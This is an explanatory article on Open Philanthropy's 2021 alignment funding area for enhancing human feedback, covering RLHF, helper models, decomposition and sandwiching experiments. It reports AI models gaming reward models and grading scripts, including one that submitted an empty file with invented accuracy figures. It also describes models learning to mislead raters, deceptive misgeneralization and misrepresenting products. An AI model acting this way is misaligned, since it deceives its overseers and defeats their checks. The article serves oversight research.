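# Techniques for Enhancing Human Feedback: Open Philanthropy's 2021 Alignment Funding Area

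## Why Open Philanthropy wanted better human feedback

In October 2021, the funder Open Philanthropy invited grant proposals in four areas of AI alignment research, one of which was "Techniques for enhancing human feedback." Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the description of the area, which called for methods to help people give accurate feedback on AI work they could not easily judge unaided.

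Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

### Human feedback and outcome metrics

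Human feedback means people's ratings or comparisons of a model's outputs, which developers use to train the model. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, such as two summaries of the same text. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. The original model then writes many more summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

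In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Paul Christiano used this method to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. Cotra recounts in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that its summaries were better than those the posters had written. But when the team optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, and the team had to add a penalty for straying too far from human examples. The reward model only estimates what people like, and with enough training the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

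The alternative to human feedback is to train a model on an outcome metric, a simple measured result such as profit or a passed test. This works very well for some tasks. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player using only the win or loss at the end of each game as its training signal. Health advice, research summary and storytelling have no such metric, and Cotra called tasks like these "fuzzy". Human feedback works on fuzzy tasks until the model's knowledge exceeds the raters'. Scalable oversight is research on supervision that stays reliable past that point. Researchers in this area try to beat a baseline called naive human feedback, in which raters get no tools, help or special procedures.

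### The argument from profit

Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* starts with the example of a powerful model trained to maximise quarterly profits. The model's easiest way to report high profits may be to steal money, manipulate whoever keeps the records, or capture the industry's regulators so that the company can sell shoddy products. Other metrics have the same problem, because every metric reaches the training process through some record or sensor, and a sufficiently capable model may score best by gaining enough power to tamper with that record or sensor.

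If people instead inspect each action and rate how good it is likely to be overall, blatant theft scores badly no matter how much money it makes. People also give high ratings for explaining why a proposed action will help, and these explanations keep them better informed and more in control.

But raters can only penalise bad actions they recognise. A model could enter into financial contracts so intricate that no rater realises they amount to theft. Raters might respond by penalising every action they do not understand. That would prevent this, but it would also make the model much less useful, since people will not be able to follow many of its best ideas. A competitor that trains its model on profit would then have the more useful model and win the market. Cotra therefore wanted to fund work on widening the range of actions that raters can judge correctly.

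The argument depends mostly on its competitive step, which concerns economics more than machine learning. If law or agreement kept models trained for profit off the market, a cautious model that did only what people could follow might be acceptable. In their background to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal relied on a similar premise, that economic and military incentives may favour deploying systems without trustworthy objectives if systems with them are much costlier or slower to build.

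Cotra argued that training on outcomes while models are too weak to falsify them only postpones the problem. Strongly superhuman systems could compromise the cameras and sensors that measure results, and researchers who had relied on those measurements would have had no practice with other training methods. Cotra did accept outcomes as a research check. For example, researchers could compare a stock-picking model trained on assisted analysts' ratings with one trained on the stocks' actual performance over a year, to see how much ability the ratings had failed to draw out.

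The closest experiment to the profit example came four years later, in *Moloch's Bargain*. El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for real product descriptions, and trained each on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. One trained version of Llama won about six percentage points more of its head-to-head contests than an even split, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one trained version of Qwen, that share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Both increases fit Cotra's worry, but they are small, and Qwen's came with almost no improvement in sales. The customers also chose between two pitches without any way to check either, so the training signal was about as close to naive feedback as to profit, and the result bears on both halves of the argument.

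### From a personal post to a request for proposals

Cotra had made the broader case in March 2021, in the post on narrowly superhuman models, meaning models that could outdo some reference group of people at a particular task. The example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, yet its answers tended to imitate a random internet user. The problem was how people who knew less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice and tell that they had. Cotra regarded this as practice for eventually supervising systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. The post proposed testing methods by "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result.

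Cotra expected three kinds of benefit. Researchers would develop tools and know-how, including how to select and train raters. People would have more trustworthy AI advisers by the time stronger systems arrived. And the work might lead to a lasting solution to alignment, or confirm one that theorists had proposed. The post gave Cotra's personal view and stated that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications on the topic.

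That had changed by August, when Bergal and Beckstead invited comments on a draft request in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*. They described the request as an experiment that might not be repeated. The draft offered up to $750,000 per project and set a deadline of 1 December. Bergal posted the final version on 28 October in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). It raised the maximum to $1 million over at most two years and set a deadline of 10 January 2022, later extended to 17 January. Anyone could apply, using two to five pages to describe the project and explain how its success would reduce the risks in question. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

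The request lists four ways in which training on human reward signals could go wrong:

- Feedback may be inadequate, because a behaviour's consequences are too difficult or too slow for people to evaluate.
- A system with bad objectives and a good understanding of its evaluators may deceive them, acting in ways that only look good.
- A system may behave well throughout training and then, in unfamiliar circumstances, competently pursue the wrong goal ("competent misgeneralization").
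- A system may behave well in training deliberately, in order to reach deployment and pursue its real goal there ("deceptive misgeneralization").

Cotra's area targeted inadequate feedback. The August draft had treated deceiving evaluators as a special case of this problem, but the October text made it a separate failure. On a strict reading, the area's stated target therefore excluded systems that deliberately mislead their raters. The other three research directions were measuring and forecasting risks, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI.

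Cotra suggested that applicants study how raters who do not know economics could reward a model for explaining it accurately, how people who speak only English could train a translator, and how raters could supervise an agent in a virtual world that they see only in part. Another question, related to the profit problem, was what happens when a model learns from both human ratings and an outcome metric that rewards something the raters often miss, such as lying in a negotiation game. Cotra especially wanted projects that fine-tuned GPT-3 or a similar model, that had non-experts oversee specialist work such as legal or medical advice, or that measured how results improved with more human labour. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models.

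### Objections and replies

The March post had already discussed at length the reasons to doubt the programme. The most serious concerns a "treacherous turn", in which a model that knows it is in training behaves helpfully until it no longer has to. Teaching non-experts to supervise medical advice does little to prevent this. Cotra largely conceded the point and called it a weakness of the proposed projects, but argued that no other tractable line of work addressed treachery directly either, and that much of the total risk came from more mundane failures. Cotra also predicted that small, harmless treacheries would show up first and give researchers something to study. This prediction is the weakest part of the defence, because it requires models to try deception before they are good at it and somebody to notice when they do.

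Cotra distinguished the programme from ordinary product development, though others might find the two suspiciously close. She said that a company would make its model bigger, choose easy tasks and hire the best experts available as raters. A researcher in this area would instead keep the model's size fixed, look for hard tasks and deliberately do without the experts, hoping to find methods that work across many subjects.

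One objection to funding this work is that companies that want useful AI will do it anyway. In 2021 Cotra guessed that all projects using human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with little of it aimed at going beyond what raters could judge. Without Christiano, who was motivated by long-term risk, a human feedback paper as good as the 2020 one might have taken another year or so to appear. Ordinary RLHF did not stay neglected, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists it among the methods that developers typically use on models that work with software tools. Cotra's case therefore rests on the harder step of helping raters judge what they otherwise could not, where the commercial incentive looked weaker.

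The last worry was that impressive demonstrations would attract investment in AI and speed up its development. Cotra put total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, roughly a hundred times the spending on this kind of alignment research. An extra dollar for the research would have to draw in about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. That seemed unlikely, though Cotra granted that demonstrations persuade investors more than written arguments do, and considered this a real drawback of the proposal.

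Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of the post. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, but for a different reason. He was alarmed that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking or could direct it to apply the medical knowledge it evidently had. He therefore saw more hope in work that found this knowledge inside the model than in work that tried to change the model's behaviour without examining its internals. He also advised stating the problem clearly and leaving the method open because, he said, 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well.

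Evan Hubinger feared that researchers told to make a model useful would spend most of their time on product engineering. He would have preferred to ask them to make GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that people working on an honesty project would tend to correct errors they could already spot, while the interesting cases are those in which the model has better information than they do. Hubinger found this partly persuasive but still worried about the engineering. The October request covered both approaches and made truthful AI a separate direction.

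Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reviewed the request in the Alignment Newsletter, liked all four directions and looked forward to the results. Shah gave separate opinions on three of the directions but only summarised the fourth, Cotra's. Cotra had earlier reported that Shah considered work on narrowly superhuman models a reasonably good baseline that a researcher with a better idea should try to beat.

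### Training on checked outcomes since 2021

Developers have since moved a good deal of training towards outcomes, at least where a program can check them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI described rewarding its R1-Zero model for correct final answers and for following a simple formatting rule. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) credits this kind of training with driving the recent progress of reasoning models.

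DeepSeek's reason for the choice complicates Cotra's picture. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to game them during large-scale training. It kept learned preference scores for general tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. But it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because longer exposure risked the same gaming. An outcome check can therefore be the safer signal when the outcome is as simple as a numerical answer, but profit is far less simple.

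Checks on longer pieces of work are also easier to fool. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available and recorded how often each model exploited one. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which starts from the same base model but was then trained with reinforcement learning. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never opened the submitted model. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures instead of a trained model. The two models differ in all their training after the base model, so the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Thaman also tested each model on only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks.

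Closing off the shortcuts reduced exploitation by 88% in relative terms without hurting performance, so better checks can solve part of the problem that Cotra hoped better raters would solve. Newer models may also be less inclined to cheat. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found a large drop in cheating in the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the models in Thaman's tests that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find.

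## The four proposed techniques and how they work

Cotra listed four strategies that applicants might develop and test: helper models, decomposition, a curriculum of judgements made after longer and longer thought, and automated checks on the ratings. The document describes each in one sentence, so the details below come mostly from experiments that other researchers ran before and after 2021.

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of salaries. The model's function sorts the list and returns the item in the middle position. This works for five salaries, but a list of four has no middle item. Its median is the average of the second and third items, but the function returns the third. For salaries of $20,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $90,000, it returns $50,000 instead of $40,000. A rater who cannot program sees tidy code, a confident explanation and a worked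 example with five salaries, and approves the function. Training then makes the model more likely to write functions like this one.

### Helper models

A helper model receives the task and the answer, and writes something to make the answer easier to judge. It might point out flaws or contradictions, or fetch information from the internet. For the median function, a useful helper would write that the function returns $50,000 for the four salaries above. The rater can check this without reading any code, by working out the true median by hand and running the function. The rater still gives the rating, which trains the original model as before. The technique relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

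Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained one model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers listed every flaw they could find in summaries by the model, by people working honestly, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and took only slightly longer. They found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, against 27% without help. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra criticisms were not mostly mistakes.

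However, the models could sometimes recognise a bad summary but not explain what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. A helper may therefore leave out a flaw that the rater needs to know about.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew which flaws a review should catch. The researchers then used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of its reviews. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of fifty minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

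The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews removed some of the false reports, and their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone. But the contractors had a median of five years' Python programming experience. Someone who cannot program would find it harder to dismiss a false report and might reject a correct function because of it. Because of the expense, McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code.

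One response to unreliable helpers is to add a second helper that criticises the first one's criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments with people and models in which criticising a criticism was easier than criticising the original answer, and the pattern continued at further levels of criticism.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studied how much a helper should tell the rater. Raters recruited online checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this the raters saw. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the search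 results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made raters less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and produced no significant gain overall.

For the median function, this favours a helper that shows the four salaries and the resulting figure but leaves the verdict to the rater. But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after the raters had practised, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, lowered accuracy.

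### Decomposition

Researchers can split the question of whether the median function is correct into ten narrower ones, such as whether it puts the salaries in order and whether it gives the right answer for five salaries, for four, and for one. Raters answer each question, and a rule combines the answers into one rating.

If a rater answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten answers will be correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A rule that approves only functions with ten good marks would then reject about four in ten sound functions. To get all ten answers right 95% of the time, the rater would have to be about 99.5% accurate on each question.

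The same rule is much better at stopping bad functions. A function with a single flaw passes only if the rater misses that flaw and makes no mistake on the other nine questions, which happens about 3% of the time. But this assumes that one of the ten questions covers the flaw. If nobody thinks to ask about lists of even length, the median function passes however careful the rater is.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, a training method based on decomposition. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the improved model answers the sub-questions, so the person can handle harder questions. At first the model's answers are random, and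 it learns only what the person can answer alone. After that, it keeps improving as long as a person working with several copies of it does better than one copy.

They tested this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item ends up after many shuffles. The method splits the question of where an item is after 20 shuffles into where it is after ten and where an item in that position goes after ten more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a person, so the experiment could not show whether people can split up real tasks.

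In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used feedback from real people on a real task, summarising novels. A program cut each novel into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each section. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, so they never had to read the whole novel. Collecting feedback from people who had read the novel would have cost more than fifty times as much per example.

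For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books and scored the summaries out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a six and more than 15% got a five, which human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors in lower-level summaries carried over into the higher-level ones.

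Splitting the text caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and only the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A labeller judging a higher-level summary would have seen only the model's version. Programs can fail in the same way when each part looks sensible alone but the parts don't fit together correctly.

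The book project split the text by a fixed rule. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes training a model to split programs, to make them easier and faster for people to repair.

More recent work applies decomposition before the model starts the task. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system for people who want a website but cannot specify one in detail. It divides the project into a tree of topics and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. Users can answer that they do not know or do not care, and their answers shape the later questions. The system then writes a requirements document. In the median example, before anyone writes the code, the system might ask what the function should do with an even number of salaries.

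Zhou and colleagues scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it met. Over 37 cases, the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.359 after an ordinary conversation and 0.554 with their method, the 54% improvement reported in their abstract. This was the best of three results, and the ordinary conversation was a weak comparison, since Google's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. Compared with the better of the two alternatives for each model, their method scored 33% higher with GPT-5, 19% higher with Gemini and 4% higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

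A language model that had the intended requirements simulated the users in these 37 cases, and another model scored the results. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask questions that drew fewer "don't care" answers, a training signal that doesn't require an expert. This raised its average score only from 0.527 to 0.536, while adding an automated stand-in for an expert evaluator raised it to 0.559.

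The system therefore helps people say what they want, whereas Cotra asked for help judging what a model has done. A clear requirement about lists of even length would make the median function's error easier to spot, but someone would still have to check the code against it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding and settle firmly on the wrong goal.

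### A curriculum of longer judgements

People often change their minds about a piece of work once they have had time to examine it. Cotra suggested training a model on judgements made after 1 minute, 10 minutes and 1 hour, then testing whether it also did well according to judgements made after 5 hours. This would save time, because a hundred 5-hour judgements take 500 hours, enough for 30,000 one-minute judgements. If a model could learn from the shorter judgements how opinions change with thought, it could aim for the verdict people would reach after 5 hours without being trained on judgements that took that long.

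The request left the design open. One possibility is to include each rater's time limit in the reward model's input, train it on ratings from the three shorter times, and use it to predict the rating at five hours. With the median function, a rater might approve after a minute, still approve after ten minutes spent checking the five-salary example, and find the error within an hour by trying other lists. The reward model could learn from many such ratings that functions with untested cases tend to lose approval, and give a new function of this kind a lower score before anyone had studied it for long.

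This fails if raters still miss the flaw when given extra time. If the 1-minute, 10-minute and 1-hour judgements all contain the same error, the model learns that the error is acceptable. Training could also favour flaws that take slightly longer to find than the raters have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in an experiment where raters had 3 to 10 minutes per answer. After RLHF, raters' approval rate for wrong answers rose by 18.3% on programming tasks, although the model had become no better at the tasks. The experiment did not include longer judgements, so it does not show whether an hour would have been enough.

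There is little direct evidence for the time curriculum, though *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) compared immediate and later opinions. Eight people used chatbots normally for two weeks and rated the answers, and a browser extension asked them to rate some again when a related email arrived. They re-rated 71 conversations, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 of them. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045).

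Some of those people had tried the advice or looked it up, and one had told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. The later ratings were therefore based on outcomes as well as longer thought. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings.

Any test of the curriculum would also have to control how long raters spend on each judgement. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that chess moves that took longer were worse on average, largely because players spent longer on harder decisions. But when moves took equally long, players with more time left on the clock chose better ones. If raters could stop whenever they liked, the longest judgements might look the least reliable only because they concerned the hardest functions.

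### Automated quality control

Raters also make careless mistakes. Software can look for these by checking whether other raters agree, how the rater did on questions with known answers, and how quickly the rating came. Before the model trains on the ratings, the software discards those that are probably wrong or gives more weight to those that are probably right.

The simplest check is a majority vote. Suppose three raters judge the median function independently and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35%, which is worse than a single rater. This is the likely outcome if every rater tries the function only on the five-salary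 example, and adding more raters would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

Real raters seem to share errors. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among about five or six raters were right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences probably misled many people at once.

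*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which ten volunteers read text from AI sessions and judged whether the AI had actually followed its instructions about how to work. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 responses in which it had. The study was small and its task was deliberately hard, but collecting more votes does not help if the text lacks the evidence needed to judge.

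A check on human raters works better if it makes different mistakes from theirs. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Its accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations.

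McAleese and colleagues used their critic to choose which human ratings to re-examine. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and had people review the answers in which it flagged a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated answers that had been rated flawless, without seeing a criticism, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but they suggest that a critic can direct reviewers to the ratings most worth re-examining.

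Software can also choose a question that exposes the blind spot. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022), 11 non-programmers helped label database queries for 240 requests. For each request, the system took several candidate queries, searched for a small database on which they gave different results, and asked which result was right. One request was for the first names of students who had both a cat and a dog. The system could test it with a database in which Alice Jones had a dog and Alice Smith had a cat. A query that confused the two students would wrongly return "Alice".

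Because people make mistakes, the system used Bayes' theorem to lower the probability of rejected candidates instead of eliminating them. If two candidates start out equally likely and raters are right 90% of the time, one answer makes the favoured candidate nine times as likely as the other, and a second, independent answer for it makes it 81 times as likely. The system could compare the median function with a correct version, find that the two differ on lists of even length, and show the rater the four salaries. It finds flaws only where candidates disagree, so it would need another candidate that is correct or at least has different errors.

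## Sandwiching: testing whether non-experts can supervise a model

A non-programmer who approves the faulty median function believes the rating is correct. If researchers give this rater a helper model, the rater may approve the function again with more confidence. The ratings alone cannot show whether the model helped, because the rater doesn't know enough to tell whether they are correct. Any test of the techniques in Cotra's area has this problem, since the techniques are meant for tasks that raters judge badly.

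Cotra proposed picking tasks that experts can judge well, then having non-expert raters work without the experts' help. She called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives examples from coding, economics and translation. Software engineers could train a model to write short functions with their own demonstrations and feedback. Researchers would then look for a technique that lets people who cannot code train a model equally well. Economists could train a model to answer long questions about economics, and people who know very little about the subject would try to match the result. For translation between English and French, bilingual people would set the standard, and people who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, would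 try to reach it. The non-experts could use helper models, decomposition or any other technique under test.

Cotra's preference for non-expert raters on legal, medical, programming and physics tasks creates the same situation as sandwiching, though the October request does not use the term. Specialists in each field can judge afterwards whether the non-experts' ratings were good.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a research plan. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but lack some necessary skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires, but does not use it reliably when simply asked. The experts could supervise the model properly, but serve only as a reference. Until the final check, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts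 have already written. For example, a non-programmer may not look up lists of even length in a Python textbook, because no equivalent textbook will exist when a model knows more than every expert. Cotra later said she should have stressed this rule more.

In the plan's inner loop, the non-experts keep working on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then examine it and compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and start again, until they can say how often techniques of that type fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The goal is a technique that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt for many kinds of task, because nobody will be able to run the outer loop once a model is more capable than every expert.

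The outer loop can pass expert knowledge to the raters. If a programmer finds the median function's error and the researchers respond by telling raters to try lists of different lengths, the next group will catch that error because a programmer found it first. Cotra's post warns against procedures that depend on the researchers' understanding of a subject in ways that would not carry over to other subjects. Researchers therefore need to test the revised technique on a task they did not use to revise it.

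### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, which the company had trained with RLHF to be helpful. They simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts.

One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, which made them non-experts. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so that any benefit from practice would favour the unaided condition.

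The researchers dropped one person from each task. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they did not count as non-experts here. The table gives the average accuracy of the other four.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |
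| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

Bowman and colleagues did not calculate the last row, but it follows from their figures:

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

This is 18.2/32.8 for MMLU and 28.2/44.9 for QuALITY. A value of 0 means the help made no difference, and 1 means the non-experts did as well as the experts.

The share of the gap closed can overstate how well a technique works. Someone who copied the model's best answers would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY without supervising anything. The expert figures are also rough. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from teams of readers with no time limit. If the four participants' answers are instead combined, with more weight on confident ones, the share closed becomes 50% on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. With 100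 questions per condition, chance could move any of the human scores by several points.

Still, people scored higher with the model than either they or the model did alone. The strategies in their notes may explain why. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, to avoid being swayed early by a wrong answer. They also presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, because the assistant tended to defend its earlier statements. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and checked that these appeared in the story.

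These methods sometimes failed. One question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant tested the options one at a time, but the assistant's answers wrongly ruled out authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership instead. The answers were contradictory, ranking laissez-faire leadership last in one conversation and authoritarian leadership last in the next, but somebody who did not know the experiment could not tell which ranking to doubt.

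Confidence was a poor guide to such errors. On MMLU, participants' average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to overestimating it. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too unreliable for high-stakes use. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two later studies of human oversight, also found that it is difficult to usefully help people who see the output of an AI that is usually right.

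The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. The answers probably taught them little about the subjects, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But the answers let participants see which ways of questioning the assistant worked. People supervising a model that no expert can check would not have that feedback, and would have to decide without it when their method was good enough to rely on. Bowman and colleagues considered this one of the main difficulties that sandwiching is supposed to test.

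They listed other limits too. Removing the two strongest participants made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had probably trained on similar ones. Participants could get only the information the model gave when asked, and the model may have contained more. Bowman and colleagues took the improvement over the model's own score as evidence that the model had abilities that score didn't reflect, but some of the improvement may have come from knowledge that the participants had and the model lacked.

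### What the expert check can catch

Some readers of Cotra's post thought that training on human judgement was bound to fail, because a model learns to produce work that looks good to people whether or not it is good. One of them considered sandwiching the most promising part of the post because experts check the work, but gave an 80% chance that nobody could get the method to succeed across many subjects without a major conceptual advance. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem, and that it could be anything from pretty easy to very hard. The commenter answered that people had faced very similar problems for centuries without finding a good solution, and gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, yet an owner with legal training will usually get a better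 contract than the two of them together.

The expert check catches work that fools only non-experts, such as the median function, but not work that also fools experts. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because researchers who keep revising a technique until the experts approve may select for whatever the experts overlook. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the draft. He thought people who are hard to fool could check a system built not to fool people who are easily fooled, provided the researchers did not try too many times or with too capable a system.

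Another objection is that experts and non-experts may differ in their values as well as their knowledge. Suppose most of the non-experts oppose abortion and most of the experts support legal access to it. A technique that led the non-experts to train a model with the experts' views would count as a success, although neither group had made a factual mistake. The critic who raised this was pessimistic about sandwiching for moral questions. Another commenter replied that avoiding catastrophe depends much more on values that almost everyone shares and rarely states, such as that a design for a fusion power plant should not double as a design for a bomb. The expert check works best where people agree on what a good answer is, as they largely do for code and translation, because otherwise it measures agreement with whichever group the researchers called experts.

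Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to measuring oversight by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score above 90% while providing no oversight. Participants in a sandwiching experiment would also score well without providing oversight if the model were usually honest and they trusted it completely.

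They propose running each question twice, with the model arguing once for the true answer and once for a false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after the honest argument, and the false answer 0.6 after the dishonest one, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes whatever the model argues scores zero. In a small trial with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the score was worse when the judge questioned a single model than when it answered alone. The participants in the 2022 experiment also questioned a single model, but nobody had told it to mislead them, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have fared against one that was trying to. A weakness of the new measure is that it assumes a model told to lie does so the way a genuinely deceptive model would.

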